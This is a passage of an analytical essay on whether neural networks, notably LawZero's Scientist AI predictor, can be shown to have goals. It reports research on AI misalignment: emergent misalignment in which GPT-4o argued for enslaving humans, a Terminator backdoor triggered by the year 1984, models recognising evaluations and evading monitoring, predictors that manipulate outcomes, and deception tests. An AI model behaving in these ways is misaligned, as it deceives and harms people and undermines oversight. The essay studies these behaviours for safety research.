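Small changes to the training inputs greatly changed the agent's behavior. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in 2 percent of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. On levels with the coin at the very end, an observer could hardly distinguish these agents from the original one.

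In 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues reported a similar effect in a language model in *Emergent Misalignment*. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. In conversations that had nothing to do with code, the model then gave malicious advice and argued that AI should enslave humans. A researcher who had scored forecasts only on programming tasks could have predicted the model well with the rule "it writes insecure code", but would have had no reason to expect its behavior in those other conversations.

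The experiment in *weird generalization and inductive backdoors* is closer to the mouse with the light. The researchers trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator from the second film and later ones. If a prompt gave the year as 1984, when the first film came out and the Terminator was a killer, the model adopted malevolent goals. This trigger never appeared in the training data, so the change would have had no weight in an average over the training inputs. Someone who knew the films could perhaps have predicted the change by supposing that the model plays whichever Terminator fits the date. But that prediction depends on knowing what each Terminator wants, so it isn't clearly free of goals.

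The UK's AI Security Institute warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. Current models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, as cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. For such a model, an input's resemblance to a test is a signal much like the mouse's light. A gain of zero during testing may therefore not hold for inputs that the model takes to be real.

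### Changing what the actions do

An experimenter can change how the world responds to the network, rather than wait for unusual inputs. Kenton and colleagues use this idea in the test that the thermostat failed, which checks whether a system would change its policy if its actions had different effects. Their main example is a mouse on ice, with one square to its left and one to its right. The mouse chooses a direction and goes that way 75 percent of the time; otherwise it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right 90 percent of the time.

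If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70 percent. If it chooses left, the chance is 30 percent. A mouse that wants cheese will therefore always choose right, and so will a mouse that turns right out of habit. An observer who only watches can predict both perfectly with the rule "it turns right", so attributing a goal to either doesn't improve the predictions.

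The experimenter can now move the cheese, or make the ice so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the side it didn't choose.

| Chance of going the chosen way | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese after choosing left | Chance of cheese after choosing right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | 30% | 70% |
| 75% | 10% | 70% | 30% |
| 25% | 90% | 70% | 30% |
| 25% | 10% | 30% | 70% |

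A mouse that wants cheese and knows about the change should choose left in the second and third cases and right in the fourth. The third case is the most informative, because the mouse has to aim away from the cheese to get it. A mouse with a habit of turning right will keep turning right. If the four cases are equally common and the mouse chooses as a cheese-seeker should, the rule "it turns right" is correct only half the time. The best forecast that stays the same in every case is then even odds, and attributing the goal improves on it by 0.69 nats per choice. A four-line table of the mouse's choices would predict as well as the goal, but the observer could write it only after seeing the mouse in all four cases.

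Interventions can also distinguish what the mouse wants from what it uses to get it. Kenton and colleagues imagine cutting the link between the mouse's position and its chance of getting cheese. If the mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. Passive observation can't easily show this, because reaching the right square and getting the cheese usually happen together.

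The mouse must have a way to find out about the change, for example by learning over many trials, so a network whose weights no longer change generally fails the test. But this depends on the network's input. If an experimenter writes in a language model's prompt that a button now does the opposite of what it used to do, the model may press a different button without any change to its weights. The intervention is then another kind of input, and the experimenter can measure predictive gain on it in the usual way.

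The experimenter still has to choose which interventions to test. If they lower the chance that the cheese is on the right from 90 to 80 percent, choosing right gives a 65 percent chance of cheese and choosing left gives 35 percent. The mouse should still choose right, so an experimenter who tried only this change would wrongly conclude that it doesn't adapt.

MacDermott and colleagues also object that the method requires the researcher to decide which variables describe events, such as where the mouse ends up, and which describe the mechanisms behind them, such as how slippery the ice is. They show that the same mouse can count as an agent in a diagram with mechanism variables but not in one without them, although the two diagrams describe essentially the same situation. The method also gives only a yes-or-no answer, whereas MEG gives a degree.

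They suggest combining the two approaches by measuring MEG under interventions, but leave this for later work. This would help separate a mouse's goals from its habits, though the researcher would again have to decide how much weight to give each changed world. A mouse that adapts only in the third case would score high if the researcher often made the ice very slippery, and low if the researcher rarely did.

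### What the supposed goal is about

The choice of target variables can hide a goal even if the inputs are ideal. For example, an observer who tests only whether a mouse seeks cheese can miss that it seeks warmth. The mistake can be harder to see when the observer has measured something else that matters to the mouse.

Suppose a green light means the cheese is safe, and a red light means it will give the mouse an electric shock. The mouse always goes to the cheese when the light is green and away from it when the light is red. The lights are equally common, so the mouse goes to the cheese half the time. MEG is zero if the target variable is only whether the mouse reaches the cheese, but 0.69 nats, the highest possible score, if the variable also distinguishes a safe meal from a shock. The first variable is too coarse because it groups the outcome the mouse wants with the one it avoids.

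Finer variables can also raise the maximum score. Suppose a mouse can run in eight directions and always runs straight at the cheese. If the target variable records only which half of the grid the mouse reaches, a forecaster can narrow the mouse's choice to four directions, for a gain of ln 8 − ln 4, or 0.69 nats. If it records the exact direction, the forecaster can predict the choice perfectly, for a gain of ln 8, or 2.08 nats. The mouse does the same thing in both cases, so scores based on different target variables aren't directly comparable.

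Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. Excluding trials in which the line was on the way to the gem, it chose the gem 89 percent of the time. A forecaster who thought the agent was after yellow things, and gave the gem a probability of 89 percent, would have had an error of 0.35 nats per trial, about half that of even odds. A forecaster equally confident that it was after lines would have had an error of 1.98 nats, far worse than even odds. The two would have made the same predictions in the training mazes, where the target was both yellow and a line.

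Xu and Rivera face a similar choice. They judge a policy by how likely it is to come from a randomly chosen reward function, which can give rewards in every state or in only a few. They expect policies for rare rewards to look further ahead, so the same policy can seem more or less directed at a goal depending on which kind of reward they draw.

### Measuring something closer

A researcher may not know what distant outcome a network is pursuing, but may be able to measure something that lies on the way to it. MacDermott and colleagues prove a theorem that helps in this case. As they put it, an agent with a goal for next week must also have one for tomorrow. More precisely, if a system's decisions give no further information about a distant outcome once some nearer variables are known, then MEG for the nearer variables is at least as high as for the distant outcome.

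The nearer variables have to include everything that affects which intermediate result the system should want. In the example with the shocks, whether the mouse reaches the cheese isn't enough, because the light also determines what happens to the mouse. If the light is included, the theorem applies and the score is 0.69.

If a language model affects the world only through its text, the nearest possible variables are that text and the prompts and other circumstances behind it. The model's score for those variables must be at least as high as its score for any distant goal. But a utility function over the model's own text can copy its policy. Measuring closer to the system's actions therefore makes a researcher less likely to miss a goal, but it also makes a high score less informative.

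MacDermott and colleagues therefore describe MEG as the evidence that a chosen set of variables gives about goal-directedness, and warn that lack of evidence need not mean lack of goals. Kenton and colleagues find the same dependence in their method. In one of their examples, a designer who wants a thermometer to give correct readings draws a blueprint for it. If a researcher leaves the accuracy of the readings out of the model, the method identifies the thermometer as what the designer wants. If the researcher leaves out the blueprint instead, the method identifies the thermometer as the designer's decision. Kenton and colleagues don't regard either answer as unreasonable, since each is right for the variables in the model.

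Anyone claiming that a network has no goals therefore has to specify the target variables, how finely they are divided, the inputs, how often each input occurs, and any changes to the effects of the network's actions. For the mouse with the rare light, a researcher could truthfully claim that with the light off, no utility function over getting the cheese predicts the mouse's behavior better than even odds. The claim would be false without the words "with the light off", and dropping "over getting the cheese" would extend it to warmth, shelter and everything else a mouse might seek, none of which the researcher has tested.

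## Does a network trained only to predict pass the test?

LawZero, the nonprofit Yoshua Bengio founded to build Scientist AI, says that one part of the system, the predictor, has no goals. It means that the predictor has no preferences about what its answers cause in the world. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* defines a goal-directed system as one that prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. By this definition, a network trained to give accurate probabilities that a scan shows a tumour has no goal. If its engineers gave tumours twice as much weight as healthy scans, it would have a preference.

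The predictor takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the statement is that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the predictor returns 0.05. Training pushes the answers toward a *Bayesian posterior*. Engineers define one by giving every possible explanation of the data a starting probability, higher for shorter explanations. The laws of probability then determine how the data should change these probabilities.

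Most of the available data is text that people wrote for a purpose. LawZero therefore plans to rewrite a sentence such as "the Earth is flat" as a record that a particular person wrote it on a particular date. The predictor then has to explain why the person wrote the sentence, and its truth is only one possible explanation.

In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues argue that a network has no coherent goals at the start of training, when its weights are random, and that the ideal scientist that training aims at has none either. They worry that the network might acquire goals in between.

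### Training that ignores what the answers do

To prevent this, Bengio and colleagues require training to be *consequence-invariant*, meaning that nothing in it may depend on an answer's effects after its release. Engineers may not reward the predictor for good results in the world, or even choose between saved versions of the network by checking which one's forecasts did better after release. The predictor can still learn to forecast the consequences of its own answers, and should do so when asked.

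An example in the same paper shows why accuracy alone wouldn't be enough. A number goes up or down by one at each step, and the predictor's forecast influences the direction. If the predictor gives a chance of going up between 25 and 75 percent, that becomes the actual chance. A predictor could give 75 percent whenever the number is below 10 and 25 percent whenever it is above. This would keep the number near 10, and every forecast would be accurate.

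Bengio and colleagues rule this out with a symmetry condition. If two futures are mirror images and the starting probabilities favour neither, the predictor must treat them alike. A predictor that pushes the number up from −5 must push it down just as hard from 5, so it can't drive the number toward 10 from both points. The condition excludes a large class of goals but not all of them. As Bengio and colleagues note, the predictor can still drive the number toward zero, because that behaviour is its own mirror image. They require symmetry only of the training process, since a half-trained predictor will make lopsided mistakes.

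### The statistical signature of intention

Bengio and colleagues accept that it is hard to be sure a system has an intention, but they think there is a recognisable sign of one: the system reliably produces an outcome that unaimed behaviour would almost never reach. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) illustrates this with Go. Suppose that only one move in a hundred is good enough against a reasonable opponent, and that a player has to find about a hundred such moves. A player who moves at random will succeed with probability 0.01<sup>100</sup>, or 10<sup>−200</sup>. Bengio uses the negative logarithm of this probability, about 664 bits, as a score for agency.

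Like MEG, the score compares behaviour with chance, so it has the same weakness. Random typing would produce the first 200 digits of pi with a probability of 10<sup>−200</sup>, but nobody needs to attribute a goal to a program that prints them. Bengio adds that an agent must reach its goal robustly, despite randomness and even opponents. This excludes the pi program but not the thermostat. A thermostat that makes one correct on-or-off decision every hour for a year, despite cold nights and people opening windows, scores 8,760 bits, even though one short rule predicts all of its decisions.

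The trace is therefore better evidence that something needs explaining than that the network has a goal. Bengio and colleagues use it mainly to argue that training will rarely produce a harmful predictor by accident. They compare such a predictor to a needle in a haystack, which a search will find only if some signal shows that it is getting closer. Their training provides no signal about the effects of answers.

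### A bound on harm

Their main theorem states this argument as a bound. The designers specify a harmful event, such as people losing the ability to shut the system down. Before the system releases an answer, a *guardrail* uses the predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the probability of that event compared with giving no answer. If the increase reaches a set threshold, the system withholds the answer.

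The guardrail relies on the predictor's own estimates, so a predictor that underestimates harm can get past it. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor *dangerous* if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the harmful event by more than a chosen amount, compared with never answering at all. (Log-odds are the logarithm of the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Going from 1 percent to 2 percent raises them by about 0.7.)

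They then sort all possible predictors into bands by their training loss, so that each band contains predictors that are about equally far from the posterior. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the weights are random. Let *C* be the largest factor by which training multiplies that share in any band. Then, at every step of training:

*probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R*

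If one predictor in a billion is dangerous in the worst band, and training makes dangerous ones at most a thousand times more common, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. The theorem uses bands of predictors with similar accuracy because training is meant to find accurate predictors, which are extremely rare among random networks. The relevant quantity is therefore the fraction of predictors within each band that are dangerous.

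The proof takes only a few lines, and how much it shows depends on how large *R* and *C* are, which nobody can compute in practice. To suggest that *R* is tiny, Bengio and colleagues imagine a predictor that screens a mental-health chatbot's replies. Seriously harming 100 healthy users might take 100 wrongly approved replies per user, or 10,000 in all. If one predictor in a hundred makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the share of predictors that make all 10,000 is 10<sup>−20,000</sup>.

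Bengio and colleagues offer the figure only as an illustration, since the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the figure is so small almost entirely because it treats the errors as independent. A single misconception, such as that flattery never hurts anyone, could produce most of the 10,000 errors, and it might be about as common as any one of them. Bengio and colleagues expect systematic misconceptions to conflict with other things the predictor has learned and so to increase its loss. That is plausible for crude misconceptions, but less so for a subtle one that little of the data bears on.

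The argument for a small *C* is that training contains no signal about harm, so it could favour dangerous predictors only through an accidental correlation with something it does reward. Researchers could refute a proposed value of *R* by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but failing to find any wouldn't confirm it. The safety case also assumes that the posterior itself would be safe behind the guardrail. It measures harm by the posterior's probabilities, which could be wrong if the data contains too little information about some danger.

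Even if all these assumptions hold, a bound on harm doesn't amount to a claim that the predictor has no goals. Suppose a predictor slants its answers to get more people to take up chess. Attributing that goal to it would improve forecasts of its answers, but the predictor isn't dangerous if the harmful event is losing the ability to shut it down. Conversely, a predictor whose errors happen to push in the same direction can be dangerous without having any goal. Bengio and colleagues intend the bound to hold whether the errors come from a hidden planner in the weights or from ordinary inaccuracy.

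They also couldn't easily extend the bound to every goal. They argue that dangerous predictors are rare because great harm requires many coordinated errors. But a predictor might need only a slight bias in a few answers to encourage people to play chess, and slight biases aren't rare.

### Wanting to be right

The goal of modeling the world accurately and neutrally seems to fit a good predictor perfectly, and LawZero calls it the predictor's "single overarching aim". To forecast the predictor's answer to a question, someone can work out the right answer and expect that, much as Dennett's chess player worked out the best move and expected the computer to make it.

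Accurate prediction also resembles the result of an intention statistically, because it is unlikely to happen by chance. Random guessing would get a thousand yes-or-no questions all right with a probability of one in 2<sup>1000</sup>, while an excellent predictor might do it reliably. Training also provides a signal of progress toward accuracy, because the loss measures how accurate the predictions are.

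Suppose a predictor answers yes-or-no questions and is right 95 percent of the time. A forecaster who gives even odds on each answer has an error of 1 bit per answer. A forecaster who knows the facts and assumes the predictor wants to be right has an average error of 0.29 bits. But the rule "its answer matches the facts 95 percent of the time" gives the same error without assuming a desire. As with the thermostat, assuming a goal adds nothing to the rule unless the two lead to different forecasts in some case.

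LawZero can't defend the no-goals claim just by saying that the forecaster is only taking the design stance. Someone who takes that stance toward a calculator expects it to show 56 after they enter 7 × 8 because they assume that it works, not that it wants to get the answer right. But designers built chess programs to find winning moves, so a forecaster could predict those moves too by assuming that the program works as designed. The same argument would therefore imply that chess programs have no goals, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* counts them as goal-directed.

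The design stance is also less reliable for a neural network than for a calculator. Engineers design the training but not the resulting weights, which is why the design stance failed to predict that the agent would run past its coin.

Still, a device that calculates probabilities and an agent that wants accurate ones would behave differently if they could act as well as answer questions. Fornasiere and colleagues give the example of two theories that fit all past observations equally well. Suppose one theory gives a new drug a 90 percent chance of working and the other gives it 10 percent. If the theories are equally probable, the posterior probability that the drug works is 50 percent, and Scientist AI is meant to report that figure and do nothing more. An agent that wanted accuracy would have a reason to seek an experiment, because knowing which theory was right would let it lower its average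 error from 1 bit to 0.47 bits.

Engineers could test this by letting a network request more data and seeing whether it does so without being told to. If it never did, even when more data would obviously help, "it calculates from what it has" would predict its behaviour better than "it wants to be accurate". LawZero is still building Scientist AI, so its restraint is planned but has not yet been observed.

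A second reply is that the goal of accuracy concerns only the answer, not the world. A chess move is good because of what it leads to, whereas the right answer to "Is 91 a prime number?" is right whatever anyone does after hearing it. A system could therefore get such answers right without preferring one future to another.

This reply faces a problem when a forecast affects the outcome it predicts. LawZero's example is a footballer playing for Brazil who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the game. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* accepts that an AI maximising its long-term accuracy would be a concern, because one good strategy is to make the world more predictable.

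Suppose a predictor forecasts the probability of a run on a bank, and depositors read the forecast. If the forecast is 30 percent, the probability of a run is 30 percent, but if it is 99 percent, depositors panic and the probability is 99 percent.

| Published forecast | Probability of a run | Is the forecast accurate? | Average error, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | Yes | 0.88 |
| 99% | 99% | Yes | 0.08 |

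An agent that wants the smallest possible error will publish a forecast of 99 percent and cause the run. Scientist AI's designers try to take this choice away from the predictor. They ask it how likely a run would be if it published 30 percent, and how likely if it published 99 percent. Separate software then chooses which forecast to release, using criteria that people can read and check, and might pick the one that does less harm.

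The reply about the answer and the world is therefore stronger than the one about design, because it can be tested. If the predictor favors answers that would make the future easier to predict, it has a goal about the world. If it doesn't, attributing that goal to it makes our predictions of its answers worse.

However, the reply also narrows LawZero's claim. If the network's own outputs can count as target variables, "it wants to give the right answer" is a goal attribution like any other, though it adds nothing to the rule. MacDermott and colleagues exclude a system's own actions from the target variables, and LawZero needs a similar restriction. The claim would then be that no goal about the *effects* of the answers improves on the description "it returns the posterior".

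LawZero's definition of caring, given in a footnote, doesn't quite capture this. It counts a system as caring about the consequences of its outputs if those consequences influence the outputs in any way. But the guardrail uses the predictor to forecast what will happen if the system releases an answer, and that forecast should depend on those consequences. The definition needs to distinguish forecasting a consequence from choosing an answer to bring it about.

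### Whose goals are they?

A predictor must often predict human behaviour. If someone asks Scientist AI whether a con man will demand a deposit from his victim, the easiest way to forecast the answer is to think about what the con man wants. This goal is plainly the con man's rather than the predictor's, because the question is about him.

The mistake is easier to make with a language model, because it can write the con man's next letter itself. Fornasiere and colleagues say that a model trained on human text isn't goal-directed "as a predictive model", but that it often acts like an agent because it picks words as humans would, and humans are agents. Scientist AI doesn't entirely escape the problem. Bengio and colleagues note that someone could in principle use it for ordinary next-word prediction by asking it for the probability of each possible continuation of a text.

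Knowing what the subject of a biography wanted makes the biographer's next sentence easier to predict, but it doesn't show that the biographer wants the same thing. The subject's desires are facts about the person described, like age or height, whereas attributing a goal to a network is a claim about why it produces its outputs. An experimenter can distinguish a character's desires from the network's goals by keeping the network the same and changing the character.

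Suppose a language model writes thousands of haggling letters, half as a seller and half as a buyer. Each letter proposes either a higher or a lower price. The model proposes a higher price in 90 percent of the seller letters and a lower price in 90 percent of the buyer letters.

| What the forecaster supposes | Error per letter, in bits |
|---|---|
| Nothing (even odds) | 1 |
| The network wants high prices | 1 |
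| The character wants a good deal | 0.47 |

Here a forecaster benefits from knowing the character's goal, but not from attributing a goal to the network as well. Suppose a second model raises the price in 99 percent of its letters as a seller but lowers it in only 81 percent as a buyer. A forecaster who considers the characters' goals, and assumes that the model plays every character equally well, has an error of 0.47 bits. If the forecaster also takes into account that the network itself leans toward high prices, the error falls to 0.39 bits.

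That would be some evidence that the network has a preference of its own. But the rule "it plays sellers better than buyers" improves prediction just as much. The experimenter could tell the two explanations apart by having the model write as a valuer, who gains nothing from a high price. Only the first explanation predicts valuations that are too high.

The answer also depends on what counts as the system. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* points out that a program can put a goal into a language model's prompt at every turn and act on what the model writes. If someone posts the con man's letters, the con man's goal helps predict what the whole arrangement does to real victims, even if the network would just as readily write as a police officer.

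### Role-play and belief

Researchers at Google DeepMind ran into this problem when they looked for clear examples of AI deception. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, they adopt Dennett's approach to belief and ask what a model believes while it plays a role.

One of their examples comes from MASK, a benchmark meant to measure whether models lie. The prompt casts the model as a Secret Service agent guarding a facility beneath the White House, where there has been a breach. The President then asks whether everything is secure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro promised that it was, which MASK would count as dishonest. But the model also described its own posture and expression, as in a novel, and the researchers doubt that it "believed" it was in the situation.

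They looked for other behaviour that could settle the question. When they asked Gemini what job someone who wrote such prompts would most likely have, it very often answered AI safety researcher or AI engineer. It seldom answered AI safety researcher for a comparison set of prompts from real users. They also told models to stop role-playing and describe themselves. After the MASK prompts, Gemini almost always dropped the character and gave its real identity.

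In a different prompt, the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by Alibaba. This time they found it very hard to get Gemini to say it was anything else without strong evidence or tricks close to jailbreaking. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have this effect. They concluded that telling Gemini it was Qwen had probably changed what the model believed about itself, so its false statements were better described as mistakes than as lies.

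This is the right kind of evidence by Dennett's criterion. "The Secret Service agent wants to hide the breach" and "the assistant is writing a scene about a Secret Service agent" predict the same reply to the President but different replies to the request to stop, and the second description still predicts the replies correctly after the scene ends.

A single reply can also fit two competing attributions. In another of their tests, the prompt asked a multiple-choice question about viruses, said that the right answer would help the user build a biological weapon, and told the model to reply with only one letter. Google's Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter, which looks like an attempt to deceive the user. But it often went on to explain that it was deliberately disrupting the user's plan, which a model trying to deceive the user would probably not reveal. The researchers think it more likely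 that the model was torn between refusing the request and following the instruction to reply with a letter, although it might also have tried to deceive the user and done it badly.

Neither of these needs to be a goal. The researchers compare such cases to a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may want its owner to believe it needs the toilet, or it may have learned only that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when the owner is obviously sceptical, the second, simpler explanation predicts its behaviour better. The researchers suggest testing language models by changing the circumstances in similar ways, but warn that changing the prompt can alter the model's beliefs or start new role-play, so experimenters may not be testing what they meant to.

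These results are indirect evidence about networks trained only to predict, because Gemini and Gemma were also trained to behave as assistants. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* says that such training typically makes a model goal-directed. Testing a model without this training would show more clearly how much of the behaviour comes from imitating people.

### A language model in a maze

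A model that only talks can't be observed acting against its words, so the DeepMind researchers suggest studying models that take actions. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They gave the model a text map of a square grid with walls and told it to reach a marked square, one move at a time. They tested five grid sizes and six wall densities, with ten grids for each combination and ten runs on each grid, for a total of 3,000 runs.

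| Grids | Share of moves that were best |
|---|---|
| 7 × 7, all densities | 97.3% |
| 15 × 15, all densities | 78.7% |
| No walls, all sizes | 100% |
| Densest walls, all sizes | 66.6% |

"It is trying to reach the marked square" predicts the model's moves well. In the densest mazes, where each square has only one best move, a forecaster who gives that move a probability of 66.6 percent and splits the rest equally among the other moves has an error of about 1.45 bits per move. Giving every move the same probability results in an error of 2 bits.

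Attributing a goal to the model may not predict its moves any better than a goal-free rule does. In a grid without walls, every move that brings the model closer to the marked square is a best move, so the rule "it moves closer to the mark" predicts just as well as the goal. The goal and the rule can predict different moves in a maze, where the way to the mark often leads away from it at first. But the model played worst in mazes, and a rule such as "keep going along the corridor and don't turn back" might predict many of its moves there.

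Arghal and colleagues did rule out some simple explanations for the model's behavior. They rotated and reflected the grids, and swapped the start with the destination, and found no significant difference in the model's performance. A model that merely tended to move toward one corner would have done worse on some of these grids.

Arghal and colleagues also added a key. When the model needed it to open a door, the model fetched it and reached the destination in every run. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its wrong moves were toward the key. They suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, the forecaster might predict the model's moves better by treating it as imitating someone playing a video game than as pursuing the goal in its prompt.

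In the second half of the study, they trained small networks, called *probes*, to reconstruct the map from the model's internal activity. They used these maps to see whether the model's bad moves made sense given what it "believed" about the grid. On average across grid sizes, 57.9 percent of the moves that were wrong on the real map were right on the reconstructed one. This is suggestive, but moving the target a square or two will make some wrong moves right by luck, so a comparison with randomly shifted maps would make the result more informative.

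The reconstructed map was a worse guide to the model's behaviour than the real one. About 87 percent of the model's moves were best on the real map, but only 82.5 percent were best on the reconstructed map. A forecaster would have done better with Dennett's working rule of crediting an agent with every relevant truth available to it. The reconstructed map's score rose above the real map's when Arghal and colleagues allowed several possible positions for the model and its destination, but allowing more positions also allows more moves to count as best.

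Another of their probes tried to read the model's next moves from its internal activity, without assuming any goal. Just before the model acted, the probe got the first move right 66.5 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. The probe is a kind of mechanistic forecaster, but they used it to look for plans, not as a baseline for predictions based on the goal. Its score also isn't comparable with the 87 percent, because the probe had to name the exact move, whereas several moves can count as best. So the study shows that the goal in the prompt predicts the model's moves better than chance, but not whether it predicts them better than a goal-free description would.

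### Abilities and preferences

A model may fail at a task because it can't do it or because it isn't trying. In 2025, Everitt and colleagues introduced a measure of goal-directedness that helps distinguish these cases by taking account of what a model is able to do. According to Arghal and colleagues, Everitt's team found that goal-directedness in language models differs measurably from performance and generalises across tasks. But the measure compares a model's behaviour with its abilities, while measuring predictive gain would require comparing a forecast that uses the goal with the best forecast that doesn't.

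Mazeika and colleagues, also in 2025, fitted utility functions to the choices that language models made between outcomes. With 100 outcomes there are 4,950 possible pairs, so a utility function that fits well can replace a list of 4,950 choices with 100 numbers. It might also predict choices between pairs that the researchers left out when fitting it, which the list couldn't do.

Yet a list is a weak baseline. A researcher could instead score each outcome by how warmly people usually write about it, and predict that the model will name the outcome with the higher score. This rule attributes no desires to the model, and for a network trained on human text it might predict most of the same choices. So even if attributing desires to the model fits its choices well, we can't conclude that doing so improves prediction until someone has compared it with rules like this one.

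The preferences also have to be stable enough to predict something new. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* suggests that language models' beliefs depend far more on context than those of people or animals, and their choices may shift for the same reason. If a model prefers outcome A when the researcher lists A first, but prefers B when B is first, the goal-free rule "it picks whatever comes first" predicts both answers, while a fixed preference predicts only one. A fairer test would fit the utility function and the goal-free rule to the model's answers under one wording of the questions, then score both on its answers under another.

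## Can it be shown that no goal attribution would help?

Suppose LawZero's engineers finish their predictor, try a hundred goal attributions on it, and find that none improves their forecasts of its behavior. They still won't know whether the next one would, because the no-goals claim covers every goal attribution, including those nobody has thought of. A single one that improves the forecasts is enough to refute the claim. Bengio and colleagues' safety bound avoids this problem by covering one specified harm instead of every possible goal.

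Refuting the claim is this easy only if the researcher has named a goal-free rule as the baseline. Otherwise, a goal attribution that predicts the network's behavior better than every goal-free rule tried so far might still predict it worse than one nobody has tried.

### Chaitin's limit on proof

Anyone can prove that some data has a short description by writing one down. To prove that it has none, they have to rule out every short program. They can't do this just by running the programs, because some run forever and there is no general way to tell which.

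In 1970 Chaitin had the idea for a proof that such efforts must fail beyond a certain point. His 1993 lecture *The Berry Paradox* starts from a puzzle that Bertrand Russell published and credited to G. G. Berry. The puzzle concerns the smallest whole number that takes at least a billion words to specify. Such a number must exist, because there are infinitely many whole numbers and only finitely many phrases of fewer than a billion words. But the phrase "the smallest whole number that takes at least a billion words to specify" specifies it in thirteen words.

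Chaitin changed the puzzle by replacing English phrases with computer programs, so that a number's complexity is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. He also replaced "takes" with "can be proved to take", where a proof must follow from fixed axioms by rules that a computer can check.

Now imagine a program that goes through all possible proofs in order of length. It stops when it finds a proof that some number has a complexity of at least *N* bits, and prints that number. The program needs a proof checker, which takes *c* bits, and it needs to contain *N*, which takes about log<sub>2</sub> *N* bits:

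*length of the program = c + log<sub>2</sub> N*

If *c* is 5,000 and *N* is a million, the program is only about 5,020 bits long. If it stopped, it would print a number that no program shorter than a million bits can print. This is a contradiction, so the program never stops and no such proof exists. The argument assumes that the axioms don't prove false statements about complexity.

*Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) gives a rough estimate that the limit is at most 100,000 bits for most natural choices of axioms and programming language. A record of a million fair coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity far above that, but nobody can prove it from those axioms.

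*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) illustrates how many strings this affects by supposing that the limit for standard set theory is about 5,000 bits. There are 2<sup>6000</sup> strings of 6,000 bits, and fewer than 2<sup>5001</sup> programs of up to 5,000 bits, so at most one string in 2<sup>999</sup> can be produced by a program that short. We can therefore prove that nearly all of these strings need a program longer than 5,000 bits, but can't prove it of any particular one.

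Chaitin thought the limit reflected how much information the axioms contained. Raatikainen (1998), in *On Interpreting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem*, argues that it depends on how programs are coded and, for any set of axioms, constructs a coding that makes the limit zero. The exact number therefore has little significance, but every choice of language and axioms has a limit.

### What the limit means for goals

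Suppose a researcher's best goal-free rule describes a network's past outputs in a million bits. To show that no goal would help, the researcher has to prove that every description with a goal takes at least a million bits. Chaitin's theorem rules out such a proof if any program can serve as a goal. Any program can be turned into a goal by adding the few bits needed to say "It wants to output whatever this program prints", so the proof would also show that no program much shorter than a million bits prints the outputs. That is far above the estimated limit on the lower bounds that can be proved.

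The theorem also limits people who want to show that a network has goals. Chaitin calls a program "elegant" if no smaller program has the same output. No fixed set of axioms can prove that a program above a certain size is elegant, so a researcher can't prove that a long baseline is the shortest one.

But the theorem doesn't prevent us from comparing two lengths without knowing either. Orseau and colleagues' interpreter result, which holds for any network, is one such comparison.

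The theorem also doesn't apply if the researcher considers only a finite list of goals and uses a planner that always finishes. A computer can then score every goal on the list, although this may take too long. There are only about 2,000 possible descriptions of up to ten bits, but "Go towards the cheese" takes 168 bits, and there are about 10<sup>51</sup> descriptions of that length or shorter. A computer that scored a billion of them every second would need more than 10<sup>34</sup> years.

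Finally, the theorem is about the length of exact descriptions, while predictive gain is about prediction error. Chaitin himself warned that program size is the wrong measure of complexity for physics, biology and economics.

### When a search finds nothing

Researchers usually look for a goal by adjusting a candidate until it predicts better, rather than by checking every possible candidate. When they know the utility function, MacDermott and colleagues adjust only β, which represents how reliably the system pursues it. They prove that accuracy has a single peak as β varies, so the search can't get stuck on a lower one.

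If researchers don't know the utility function, they also adjust the weights of the neural network that represents it. Accuracy may then have many peaks, and the search may stop at one that isn't the highest, so it gives only a lower bound on MEG. If the researchers also estimate expected utilities by sampling, even the lower bound is approximate.

If the search returns a score near zero, researchers can repeat it from different starting points, but every run might miss the same goal. A better check is to run the search on a system with a known goal. In CliffWorld, the search failed this check because its result scored lower than the actual reward.

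### Cases where absence can be proved

If a policy is uniformly random, it can be shown that no goal attribution would help predict it, without searching through possible goals. Suppose a mouse chooses each of four directions with probability ¼, whatever it sees. A forecaster who gives even odds has an error of 1.39 nats per move. A forecaster who thinks the mouse wants cheese, and gives the move toward it 40 percent and the others 20 percent each, has an error of 1.44. Any other departure from even odds also increases the error. This proves little about trained networks, because a network that chose its outputs this way would be useless for almost anything.

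MacDermott and colleagues also prove that MEG is zero for any target variable the system can't affect. For example, if a mouse can't affect the weather, the chance of rain is the same whatever policy the mouse follows. The most random of these policies makes every move equally likely, so assuming that the mouse wants rain predicts its moves no better than chance.

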